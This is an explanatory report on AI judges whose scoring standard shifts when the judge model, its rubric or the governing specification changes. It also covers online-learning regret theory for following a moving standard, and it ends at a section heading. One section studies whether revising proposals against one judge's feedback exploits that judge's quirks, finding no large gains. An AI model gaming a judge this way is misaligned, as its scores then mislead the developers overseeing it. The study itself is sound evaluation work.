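Gemma's new order was probably better, though. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. "Order failure" means only that the new scores don't line up with the old ones, so a developer who insisted on keeping the old order would have kept the worse judge.

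Mistral Small 3.2 had a resolution failure, giving the same score to 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, so spot-checking them would not have revealed the problem. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones. The model could apparently still find defects, but its scores no longer reflected them.

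The failure depended on the wording and the task. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the scoring prompt without changing its meaning, the spread of the new version's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points. The old version's spread was 0.94 under the original prompt, and its scores barely changed with the paraphrase. On 48 pieces of Python code, the new version was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old one but used the scale normally. So replacing a judge may require a new prompt, and a judge that fails on one task may still work on another.

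The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is the least reliable of the headline figures. Judges vary between runs, and 38% of the old version's top 30% changed when it scored the same proposals twice. The new version's scores were nearly all tied, so its selection depended mainly on how the researchers broke ties. In a later analysis, Zhang and Yang estimated how much turnover each upgrade caused beyond this run-to-run variation: 12 percentage points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma. That analysis implies a total turnover of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, instead of 59% and 39%, perhaps because it handled ties differently. By this measure, Gemma's upgrade reordered the proposals most, and the 93% figure is better evidence against the new Mistral than its turnover is.

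### Identical facts and placebos

A new judge might score differently because it has information its predecessor lacked. For instance, its training data may include some of the papers, or describe a method that the older judge's data didn't. In that case, giving both judges the same information should bring their scores closer together.

Zhang and Yang tested this on 128 proposals with the Qwen and Gemma judges. They gave both versions the same facts about the proposal, such as which datasets it would use. This narrowed the gap by 0.06 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 SD or more.

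They also tried placebo packets, which contained general facts about the research area but nothing informative about the proposal. The placebos narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 SD, more than the real facts did, so the packets' modest effect seems to come from their format rather than their information.

The experiment is less decisive about knowledge in general, because the packets deliberately left out evaluative content. They touched on only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had found. A new judge might recognise those flaws better, and supplying neutral facts would not remove that advantage.

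Lists of specific defects come closer to a fair test, since they covered 29% of the reviewers' flaws. The main result for Qwen and Gemma was inconclusive. An exploratory comparison with mismatched lists from other proposals suggested an effect, but a preregistered replication with Mistral did not find one. The replication's range of uncertainty included sizeable effects in either direction. Zhang and Yang have not tried evidence chosen by experts.

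The old Qwen judge was also more easily swayed than the new one by authoritative-sounding criticism that didn't apply. Attaching the mismatched lists to a clean proposal lowered the old version's score by 0.95 points and the new version's by 0.30.

In a further exploratory analysis, another AI model compared the old and new judges' written reasons. When a proposal's score changed by at least a point, the reasons had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No human checked this coding, but if it is roughly right, the old and new judges often noticed different flaws. That would be a problem for the formula, which assumes that both versions make the same assessments and only combine them differently. It also makes recalibration look even less promising.

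### Revising proposals to suit one judge

Replacing the judge could also expose a system that had learned to exploit the old judge's peculiarities, because its high scores should disappear under the new judge.

Zhang and Yang looked for this by having a neutral model revise 40 proposals over six rounds, using a judge's feedback each time. The proposals improved by 0.30 SD when the same judge scored them afresh. For 20 of them, the researchers also made a version with generic revisions. Judges from another model family rated the feedback-based versions 0.06 SD higher than the generic ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gains did not disappear more often for the proposals on which the old and new judges disagreed most.

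The test showed no sign of large judge-specific gains, but it could have missed effects below about 0.26 SD. It was also a mild test, because the judge had no memory of earlier rounds and six rounds of editing create far less pressure to exploit a judge's weaknesses than training does.

### An audit before the switch

Since the remedies differ so much, Zhang and Yang propose that developers diagnose a new judge before relying on it. Both versions score a few dozen anchors, for a total of about 200 calls, and the developer then runs three checks in this order:

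1. Resolution. If more than half of the new judge's scores are the same, or the separation between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30, do not deploy it.
2. Order. If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a repeat run, rescore the items or keep the old judge.
3. Origin. If neither of these problems appears but the versions disagree about more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions, recalibrate.

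Repeat runs provide a baseline because even an unchanged judge reorders some items by chance. If two versions differed only in noise, their agreement with each other should fall roughly between the levels at which each agrees with itself across runs. Agreement below both levels suggests that the order has changed by more than noise would explain.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested the thresholds on two new pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of their acceptance decisions differed. DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its flash model. Both new judges still separated clean from flawed proposals, and in both cases the audit's recommendation was to recalibrate.

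Those trials applied the thresholds for resolution and origin but not the one for order. Zhang and Yang also report how closely the versions agreed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. On the anchors, τ was 0.85 between the two GPT versions, and 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of the same version. For Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, τ between versions was also lower than both values for repeat runs. Applied strictly, the order check would therefore fail all four pairs, including the GPT pair that the audit sent for recalibration. A usable check would have to allow small changes in order.

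How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. When the researchers rescored 220 more proposals with the GPT pair, the two versions led to different acceptance decisions in 33% of cases. Recalibration reduced this to 19%, but it could not have improved a selection of the top 30%, because it never changes how the proposals rank.

Partial rescoring is a useful compromise. In a simulation with Qwen, the old scores picked out 78% of the proposals that the new judge would have put in its top 30%. Recalibrating with the anchors raised this to 83%, and combining 80 to 150 new scores with a statistical model raised it to 90–94%.

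Anchors can also give a misleading estimate of how far scores have shifted. Gemma's average shift was larger on the anchors than on the other proposals (0.30 SD against 0.11), while GPT's was smaller (0.45 against 0.73). The old Gemma judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to show how the rest of the scale should convert. A rule fitted to 24 of these anchors increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 SD to 0.74, so the scores would have been more comparable without correction.

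Zhang and Yang conclude that about 24 anchors are enough for a healthy judge if they include both clean and flawed items, and that a result near a threshold needs a larger check. Sunkavalli likewise found that rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. The anchors also have to come from the task being judged, because the new Mistral behaved so differently on proposals and on code.

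Developers cannot always keep the old judge. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider of one of the 12 judges withdrew access to it between the Portuguese and English essays. A developer who wants to compare versions has to score the anchors with the old judge before access ends.

### Rewriting a rubric to restore agreement

A developer can also change a judge by rewording its rubric, without replacing the model. Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring rubric in English and Portuguese, which was not supposed to change the standard, and compared the judges' order from strictest to most lenient. In Portuguese the order hardly changed (τ = 0.89). In English τ was only 0.56, so about 22% of the pairs of judges swapped places.

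Some developers rewrite a judge's instructions to keep the standard where it was. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, built a system that compares an AI judge's scores with human ratings as they arrive and revises the judge's prompt when the two diverge. They call the problem "judge drift", but unlike most work on changing judges, they use the term to mean a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy as the cases or the policy change. A judge that never changed how it scored any item could still drift in this sense if it scored new kinds of conversation badly.

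The experiments used conversations between customers and shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each run contained 500 conversation turns. In the drift experiments, the mix of ratings changed abruptly after item 214, and the system revised the prompt at items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The judge was either GPT-5.4-nano or a version of Gemma 4.

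One method rewrites only the rubric. A stronger AI model reads recent cases with their human ratings and writes 12 candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six by editing the current one. The system tests the candidates and the current rubric on a sample of cases and keeps whichever comes closest to the human ratings.

The rewritten rubrics worked well until the cases changed. The table shows a medium-sized version of the method with the GPT judge, on the type of stream where it did worst. The middle column gives the average distance from the human ratings, and the last column compares it with the distance for the original prompt, which was never rewritten.

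| Items | Average error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the change | 0.36 | 55% lower |
| 215–265, just after the change | 1.10 | 78% higher |
| 266–417, after the next revision | 1.33 | 106% higher |
| 418–500, after the last revision | 0.44 | 36% lower |

Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubrics had become too specialised to the earlier cases, though they did not establish this as the cause. They also cite Commey for the broader point that revising a prompt can fix known failures but break cases the system used to handle well. This is a reason for developers to test each new rubric on old successes as well as recent mistakes.

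That precaution has a drawback when the cases really have changed. In these experiments, the system wrote new rubrics from the latest batch but tested them on the batch before it. At item 265, the test cases came from items 96 to 163, all before the change, so the system may have chosen the rubric that best suited the old kind of conversation. By item 417, about half of the available test cases came from after the change, and the next rubric did much better.

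This was an extreme result. On another type of stream, the same method was 12% worse than the original prompt just after the change and 11% better after the next revision. Methods that added scored examples to the prompt were often steadier. With the Gemma judge, one of them had an average error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout those streams. By the end of the runs, all 12 combinations of method and judge outperformed the original prompt, although most did so by a smaller margin than before the change.

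Revising sooner also helped: rewriting the rubric after a run of errors, instead of on a fixed schedule, cut the rubric method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 at the best setting. These experiments are small, with three streams of each type and one set of conversations, and they assume that a human rating arrives immediately after every item. In practice ratings may be late, scarce or wrong, and a system that revises its rubric to match tired raters would write their mistakes into the judge's instructions.

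### Rewriting the specification

In PromptOps, the human ratings represent the intended standard, and the rubric changes to keep up with them. AI companies also rewrite their instructions because they have changed their minds about what they want.

OpenAI has documented this in some detail. Its Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains and evaluates models against it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several revisions:

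- In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for models that take actions on a user's behalf and reordered which instructions take priority.
- In October 2025, it extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and discouraged responses that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant.
- In December 2025, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17.
- In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance for models that predate its reasoning models.

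The guidance on emotional reliance seems to change what OpenAI counts as a good answer, whereas the removal of outdated guidance may only reflect better models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a section that told earlier models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, which newer models learn to do in training. A judge that still enforced such a rule might penalise good answers for their format.

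According to the same post, OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, and training may lag behind updates. A new model can therefore fall short of the current text even if its training worked as planned.

The revisions also affect comparisons between models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 prompts judged by GPT-5 Thinking. The judge receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for that prompt, and gives a score from 1 to 7. The test takes the median of five scores and counts a 6 or 7 as compliant. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

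Guo and Wolfe caution that they expected some of the increase, because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. An answer from GPT-4o might have satisfied the Spec at the time but fail the current version. OpenAI calls this effect small and attributes most of the rise to real improvements, but the compliance rates alone can't show how small it is. To test this directly, the same judge could grade the same answers against an older version of the Spec, with matching rubrics. The difference between the two sets of grades would measure the effect of the rewrite.

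The researchers ran a check of this sort on the rubrics themselves. People labelled hypothetical answers as compliant or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts the rubrics produced. Where the two differed, a reviewer decided whether the error lay in the rubric, the AI judge's reading of it or the human label. It would make sense to repeat the check whenever OpenAI revises the Spec or replaces the judge.

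Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and calls it a crucial part of training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that its uses include ranking responses, and that the new text moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles. When a constitution helps to rank responses, rewriting it changes the judge directly. Broad principles also leave more to the model's interpretation than fixed rules do, so replacing that model could shift the standard even if the text stays the same.

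## What can a learner guarantee when the standard moves?

A learner can stay close to a judge's changing standard if the standard does not move too far in total, and online learning theory gives fairly exact limits on how close. The main proofs assume that the loss is convex in whatever the learner adjusts, which is true for some simple learners but not for the parameters of a neural network.

### Dynamic regret, path length and variation

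For a benchmark sequence u_1, …, u_T, the formula is:

Dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t), with both sums over t = 1, …, T.

If all the u_t are equal, this is regret against a fixed choice. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) distinguishes two versions. The restricted version takes u_t to be the best choice for each round's loss. The general version lets u_1, …, u_T be any sequence, and a guarantee has to hold for all such sequences at once.

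Two quantities measure how much the target moves. Path length adds up the movements of the benchmark sequence:

P_T = Σ ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖, for t = 2, …, T.

Variation adds up the changes in the loss functions, taking the largest change over all possible choices x in each round:

V_T = Σ max_x |ℓ_t(x) − ℓ_{t−1}(x)|, for t = 2, …, T.

In the running example, where the judge switches from preferring brief answers to preferring thorough ones, let x be the probability that the learner gives a thorough answer. The learner's expected loss is x before the switch and 1 − x afterwards. The ideal benchmark is 0 for 6,000 rounds and then 1, so its path length is 1. The variation is also 1, because the losses change only once and each style's loss changes by 1.

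V_T and the path length of the best choice can grow at very different rates. If a judge becomes stricter by the same amount on every answer, V_T grows because the losses change, but the path length is zero because the best answer stays the same. If two styles are nearly tied and the judge's preference for thorough answers alternates between 51% and 49%, each swap adds 1 to the path length but only 0.02 to V_T.

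### A target that jumps every round

Suppose the judge flips a coin before each round to decide which style to prefer. Whatever the learner does, it will be wrong in half the rounds on average, or 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds. A benchmark that matches every flip has no losses, so the learner's expected dynamic regret over T rounds is T/2, and a longer run doesn't reduce the average regret per round.

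Besbes and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the variation can grow in proportion to T, every learner's worst-case regret also grows in proportion to T. If it grows more slowly than T, some learner can bring its average regret down to zero.

The second condition still allows a lot of movement. The judge can change completely if it rarely does so. It can also change in every round without settling, if the changes get smaller. For example, changes of size 1/√t add up to only about 2√T, or 200 over 10,000 rounds.

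### A bound for gradient descent

Online gradient descent is a simple method for following a moving target. After each round, the learner computes the gradient g_t, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves in the opposite direction with step size η. If the step leads outside the set of allowed choices, the learner moves to the nearest allowed one.

Let D be the diameter of the set, meaning the largest distance between two allowed choices, and let G be an upper limit on the length of the gradient. The bound then takes four steps:

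1. For a convex loss, the gradient limits how much better the benchmark can be: ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u_t) ≤ g_t · (x_t − u_t).
2. The learner's step changes its squared distance from the benchmark: ‖x_{t+1} − u_t‖² ≤ ‖x_t − u_t‖² − 2η g_t · (x_t − u_t) + η²G².
3. Together these give ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u_t) ≤ (‖x_t − u_t‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − u_t‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.
4. Now add up all the rounds. With a fixed benchmark, the squared distances cancel except at the ends, leaving at most D²/(2η). If the benchmark moves from u_{t−1} to u_t, they no longer cancel exactly, and the difference is at most 2D‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖. Over the whole run, these differences add at most D·P_T/η.

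The result is:

Dynamic regret ≤ (D²/2 + D·P_T)/η + ηG²T/2.

Ignoring constants, the regret bound is (D² + D·P_T)/η + ηG²T. Larger steps reduce the first term, the regret from reaching the target and following it, but increase the second, the regret from overreacting to single rounds. Zhang and colleagues arrange the algebra differently, so with constants included, their bound has 7D²/4 in place of D²/2.

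In the running example, T = 10,000 and D = G = P_T = 1. The bound is smallest, at about 173, when η is about 0.017. Without the constants, it is √(T(1 + P_T)), or about 141. The learner that always answers briefly makes 4,000 errors.

The actual loss would be smaller still. Once the judge changes, a learner that has settled on brief answers raises x by 0.017 a round, so x reaches 1 after about 58 rounds, and the expected number of losses is about 29. The bound is higher because it also covers worst-case judges.

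### Choosing a step size without knowing the path

The best step size in this bound is √((D² + 2D·P_T)/(G²T)), which depends on how far the target will move. The table shows the result when a developer expects a fixed standard and so sets η to 0.01, again with T = 10,000 and D = G = 1. A path length of 19 corresponds to a judge that alternates between the two styles for ten cycles.

| Path length P_T | Best step size | Bound with best step size | Bound with step size 0.01 |
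|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 173 | 200 |
| 19 | 0.062 | 624 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.142 | 1,418 | 10,100 |

The last figure is useless, since even a learner that is wrong in every round has only 10,000 losses. In general, the fixed step size gives a bound of order √T·(1 + P_T), while the best step size gives one of order √(T(1 + P_T)).

A developer rarely knows in advance how far a judge will drift. In *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out a more basic problem. A general guarantee has to hold for every benchmark sequence, and no single step size suits them all because their path lengths differ.

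Zhang and colleagues solve this with a method called Ader, short for "adaptive learning for dynamic environment". It runs several copies of gradient descent side by side:

1. Each copy has twice the step size of the one before. For 10,000 rounds with D = G = 1, eight copies are enough, with step sizes from about 0.019 to 2.4.
2. In each round, Ader outputs a weighted average of the copies' choices.
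3. It then multiplies each copy's weight by e^(−α × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If losses lie between 0 and 1, α is √(8/T), or about 0.028 here. A copy that has lost 100 more than another has its relative weight cut to about 6% of what it was.
4. Each copy takes its own gradient step.

Doubling the step size from one copy to the next is enough because some copy is always within a factor of two of the best step size. Using half the ideal step size raises the regret bound for gradient descent by only 25%.

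Ader's regret bound for the running example is about 436 with all constants included. About 84 of that comes from not knowing which copy to follow. The basic version needs feedback on every copy's choice, so the judge might have to assess eight answers per round. An improved version needs only the gradient at the combined choice.

Zhang and colleagues also show that no method can achieve a better rate. They divide the run into m equal blocks and let the target move once between blocks. Each block is then a separate problem with a fixed target, for which the worst-case regret over L rounds is known to be GD√L/2, so the total is (GD/2)√(mT). This gives a minimum of 50 for a path length of 1 and about 218 for a path length of 19. Ader's guarantees, 436 and about 1,080, are about five to nine times as large, but they grow at the same rate, √(T(1 + P_T)).

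Easy problems allow better guarantees. For smooth losses, whose gradients change gradually from one choice to the next, Zhao and colleagues replace T with a quantity that is small if the gradients rarely change between rounds or if the benchmark has little loss. In the running example, the gradients change once, so their bound is below 10, ignoring constant factors.

A general guarantee also helps with noisy judges. In the earlier case, the judge moves gradually from brief to thorough answers between rounds 5,000 and 7,000. A benchmark that matches every verdict has no losses, but it switches about 670 times, so √(T(1 + P_T)) is about 2,580. A benchmark that switches once, at round 6,000, has about 500 losses and a path length of 1, so √(T(1 + P_T)) is about 141 and the total is about 640. Both guarantees apply, so the learner can rely on the lower total without having to choose between the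 benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues consider the restricted version of dynamic regret too pessimistic. When verdicts are partly random, the best choice in a single round is weak evidence of the judge's standard, and a learner that tried to match it every round would overfit to the noise.

### Noise and lag

A learner that follows a noisy judge has to decide how many past labels to use. Using more labels averages out more of the noise, but the older ones reflect an older standard.

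Suppose the standard is a number that moves by δ each round, and each label equals the current standard plus noise with standard deviation σ. The learner estimates the standard by averaging the last w labels. The noise in the average is about σ/√w. The labels are about w/2 rounds old on average, so the estimate lags behind by about δw/2. The total error is then roughly:

σ/√w + δw/2

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the two costs trade off as follows:

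| Labels averaged | Noise | Lag | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The best window is w = (σ/δ)^(2/3), which is 100 labels here, and it gives an error of 1.5·σ^(2/3)·δ^(1/3), or 0.15. The error scales with the cube root of the drift rate, so if the standard moves ten times more slowly, the best window grows to about 460 labels and the error falls only by about half, to 0.07.

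The same formula gives the total error over a run. If the loss is proportional to the error, the variation V_T is δT. An average error proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3) then adds up to a total proportional to V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3) over T rounds. In this example, V_T is 10 and the total is about 1,500, including the factor of 1.5.

Besbes and colleagues reach this rate for convex losses in general, when the learner sees only noisy gradients. Their method takes an algorithm designed for a fixed target and restarts it every Δ rounds. If the algorithm's static regret over Δ rounds is about √Δ, the total regret is at most about:

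(T/Δ)·√Δ + 2Δ·V_T

Frequent restarts raise the first term because the algorithm must relearn from scratch each time, while rare restarts raise the second because the target can move far between them. The terms balance when Δ is about (T/V_T)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues also prove that no method has a better rate under these conditions.

For the running example, where V_T = 1, this rate gives about 464 before constants, compared with 141 from path length. It is higher because a variation budget of 1 allows much more than one switch. In the proof of the lower bound, the losses alternate at random between two nearly flat functions. Each change uses little of the budget but moves the best choice, and the noise makes it hard to detect.

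The restart method requires the developer to set Δ using an assumed limit on V_T. Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't improve if the actual variation is smaller than assumed. One way to avoid guessing the limit is to use a method whose guarantee holds over every interval of the run.

Regret also depends on the shape of the loss. With squared error, the window of 100 labels has a regret of 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125 per round, or 125 over 10,000 rounds, because squaring makes small errors much smaller. The corresponding rate is T^(1/3)·C_T^(2/3), where C_T is the path length of the benchmark's predictions. *Dynamic Regret Reduces to Kernelized Static Regret* (Jacobsen, Rudi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is the best possible rate for squared error in one dimension.

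### A moving target as one fixed point

Researchers developed the theory of dynamic regret largely separately from the older theory of static regret. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Jacobsen and Orabona, 2024) shows that the two problems are equivalent for linear losses.

They join the benchmark's choices end to end into one long vector, (u_1, u_2, …, u_T). In the running example, this is 6,000 zeros followed by 4,000 ones. The learner also maintains a long vector, and in round t it plays the t-th part. The loss in that round depends only on the t-th part, so its gradient is zero in every other part. The learner's dynamic regret against the moving benchmark then equals its static regret against the benchmark's long vector, which never changes.

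For other convex losses, the first step of the gradient descent proof replaces each loss with a linear one, so the dynamic regret is still at most the static regret of the long vector.

This lets a developer reuse algorithms for static regret. Their guarantees usually depend on the size of the fixed benchmark, and there are many ways to measure the size of a long vector. The developer could choose a measure under which some kinds of movement, such as slow drift, add little to the regret bound.

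One natural measure of drift is the squared path length, S_T = Σ ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖². If a standard moves a total of 1 in a thousand equal steps, its path length is 1 but its squared path length is only 0.001. Slow drift would therefore add very little to a regret bound based on S_T.

Jacobsen and Orabona prove that no such bound is possible in general. Any measure that assigns a small penalty to the benchmark's movement also changes the penalty for the gradients, and the guarantee depends on both. For squared path length, the gradient penalty over T rounds is T(T + 1)/2, or about 50 million for 10,000 rounds, whereas a useful bound would have a penalty close to 10,000. The guarantee therefore grows at least in proportion to T, so it gives no useful bound on average performance.

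The judge that flips a coin helps show why. Divide 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks. In the first half of each block, the benchmark drifts in small steps towards whichever style happens to win the second half, then stays there. Through hindsight alone, it has about 280 fewer losses than any learner can expect. Its squared path length is only about 1, so a bound of √(T(1 + S_T)) would limit regret to about 141, roughly half the regret any learner should expect.

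A constant factor could cover that gap, but the gap widens in longer runs. With a million rounds and blocks of 1,000, the benchmark's advantage is about 8,900 and the regret bound is about 1,400. Ordinary path length doesn't have this problem. In the shorter run the path length is about 50, so √(T(1 + P_T)) is about 710, well above the benchmark's advantage of 280.

Jacobsen and Orabona offer an alternative measure of how much the benchmark moves. They average the benchmark over stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, then add up the squared differences between neighbouring averages at each scale. Their regret bound depends on the scale with the largest total. It is worse than the usual path-length bound by at most logarithmic factors, and updating the learner takes little computation.

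### Results from 2025 and 2026

Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) replace the long vector with a function of time, u(t), that passes through all the benchmark's choices. Dynamic regret then equals static regret for any sequence of losses, not just linear ones. This preserves the curvature that makes squared error easier to handle. The method achieves the √(P_T·T) rate, up to logarithmic factors, and does not need the length of the run in advance.

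Its main weakness is the time and memory it needs. In a direct implementation, both grow in proportion to t for round t, whereas existing methods' requirements typically grow only with log T. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest standard approximations but leave open whether these would preserve the guarantees. They have also not yet found a function space that gives the best rate for squared error.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, study follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of methods that add a stabilising penalty to follow-the-leader. They cite an earlier proof that such methods can have dynamic regret proportional to T even when the environment changes only mildly, because old data slow their adaptation.

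The remedy is to discount old losses by giving a loss from s rounds ago a weight of β^s. With β = 0.99, the learner's memory is about 100 rounds. In the bound for linear regression, the term for the target's movement is proportional to β/(1 − β), and one of the terms for the difficulty of the data is proportional to (1 − β)/β. A longer memory therefore increases the movement term and reduces the data term, which is the same trade-off as between lag and noise.

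Xie and colleagues also give a new dynamic regret guarantee for online logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no labels. Many judges only accept or reject an answer, so predicting these labels is closer to what they do than predicting a number.

Other work adds conditions that a developer might face:

- Switching may be expensive. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) charges the learner each time it changes its choice, much as a company pays to test and release an updated model. The rate becomes the larger of T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3) and √T, up to logarithmic factors. For the running example, this is about 464.
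- The learner may see only the losses of the choices it tries, without a gradient. The bound in *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (2026) then includes a factor of √d, where d is the number of quantities the learner adjusts. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000.
- For exp-concave losses, a class of curved losses that includes squared error over a limited range, the number of dimensions matters as well. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026), from October, addresses how the bounds should depend on it.

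### What convexity assumes

A loss is convex if every tangent line to its graph lies on or below the graph. In higher dimensions, tangent planes take the place of lines. The first step of the proof relies on this property when it uses the gradient at the learner's choice to limit how much better any other choice could be.

Without convexity, that step fails. At the bottom of a shallow valley the gradient is zero, so the step would imply that no other choice is better, even if a deeper valley exists elsewhere.

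The running example is convex because the learner adjusts a probability and its expected loss is linear in that probability. The same is true of a system that chooses among several fixed models. A developer could freeze ten models, have the judge score all their answers each round, and adjust only how often the system uses each model. The guarantees would apply to the choice among the ten, but the system could never do better than the best of them in any round.

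Regret bounds that assume a convex loss are not guaranteed to hold when training a neural network, because its loss is not convex in its parameters. The path length, P_T, is also harder to interpret, because it measures how far the best parameters move, and a small change to a rubric could require a large change in parameters or almost none. Even if a convex bound held, a developer who measured how much the judge had drifted would not know what value of P_T to put into it.

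The closest result for neural networks in this line of work concerns Adam, a standard algorithm for training them. Xie and colleagues use dynamic regret to prove that, on losses that are neither convex nor smooth, Adam approaches a stationary point at the best possible rate. A stationary point is roughly a parameter setting that small changes don't clearly improve, and it can be much worse than the best setting. The objective is also fixed. The proof uses a moving benchmark, but that benchmark does not represent a judge whose standard changes.

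In reinforcement learning, *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for rewards that change from one episode to the next. One example is a person who teaches a robot and adjusts the rewards as the robot improves. The paper's two algorithms have dynamic regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the rewards are nearly stable.

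But their assumptions are demanding. The list of situations and actions must be finite, and the regret bound grows with its size. The way actions lead to new situations must stay fixed, and the learner needs an upper limit on the path length in advance. After each episode, the learner must also see the reward for every action in every situation, including those it didn't try. A language model has far too many possible answers for a judge to score them all.

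Even when a regret guarantee applies, it bounds only the learner's losses. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), which studies learners that try to infer a changing objective from observed decisions, cautions that a dynamic regret bound does not imply that the learner has recovered the objective at each point in time. If two standards give the same verdicts on the questions users currently ask, a learner can follow the wrong one and still have low regret. It may then make many errors when the questions change, even if the judge's standard stays the same.

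## What if nobody knows when the standard will move?

A bound on total regret over a whole run doesn't limit when the losses occur. In the running example, where the judge switches from brief to thorough answers after round 6,000, Ader's dynamic regret bound is 436. A learner could satisfy it by following the judge perfectly for 9,600 rounds and then getting the last 400 wrong. Users in those last rounds would get no good answers, so a developer who doesn't know when the standard will move needs a guarantee for every part of the run.

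### Regret on every stretch

Adaptive regret is the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds:

Adaptive regret is the maximum, over all stretches of rounds [r, s], of Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min_u Σ ℓ_t(u), where both sums run from t = r to s. The first sum is the learner's total loss on the stretch, and the second, once minimized, is the total loss of the best single fixed choice u for that stretch.

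The benchmark on each stretch is a single fixed choice, which can differ between stretches. Follow-the-leader, which picks the style with the better record so far, never switches after round 6,000. It has zero static regret over the whole run, but it loses every one of the last 4,000 rounds. A fixed choice of thorough answers loses none of those rounds, so follow-the-leader's regret on that stretch is 4,000.

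| Learner | Static regret | Worst stretch | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | 0 | 6,001–10,000 | 4,000 |
| Always thorough | 2,000 | 1–6,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong 40% of the time throughout | 0 | 1–6,000 | 2,400 |
| Switches 500 rounds late | −3,500 | 6,001–6,500 | 500 |
| Switches on time | −4,000 | None | 0 |

Hazan and Seshadhri introduced adaptive regret in 2007. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) points out a weakness in this measure. For many problems, the best possible adaptive regret over T rounds is of order √T, or about 100 for 10,000 rounds. That bound allows a learner to get every round wrong in a stretch of 100.

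Their stronger version sets a separate regret limit for each length of stretch. A learner is strongly adaptive if its regret on every stretch of τ rounds is within logarithmic factors of the best that a learner facing only those rounds could guarantee. For convex losses, that means regret of about √τ, or roughly 10 on a stretch of 100 rounds and 63 on the last 4,000.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth's fixed share, from 1998, is the simplest of the three main methods. It suits a learner that chooses among a fixed list of d options. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write it as two updates after each round:

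1. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Take a small fraction α of the total weight and divide it equally among all the options.

The weights are the probabilities with which the learner picks each option in the next round.

Without the second update, the weight of thorough answers would shrink in each of the first 6,000 rounds and take another 6,000 to recover. The second update stops any weight from falling below α/d. The learner then needs only enough rounds to multiply the weight back up from that minimum, however long the option has been out of favour.

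For one switch between two options in 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is lowest, at about 241, when α is about 0.0001 and η is about 0.096. The learner in the running example does better, with expected losses of about 85 over the whole run. It gives the two styles equal weight about 70 rounds after the change.

Those settings depend on how often the standard moves. Fixed share also has an adaptive regret bound, but only for stretches up to a length that the developer chooses in advance. For two options and stretches of up to 100 rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' formula gives a bound of about 18. With the same settings, all 10,000 rounds can be covered only by adding up the bounds for 100 such stretches, which gives about 1,800. Settings chosen for 10,000 rounds lower the total to about 233, but that bound is useless for limiting regret in any particular 100 rounds.

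### Restarts

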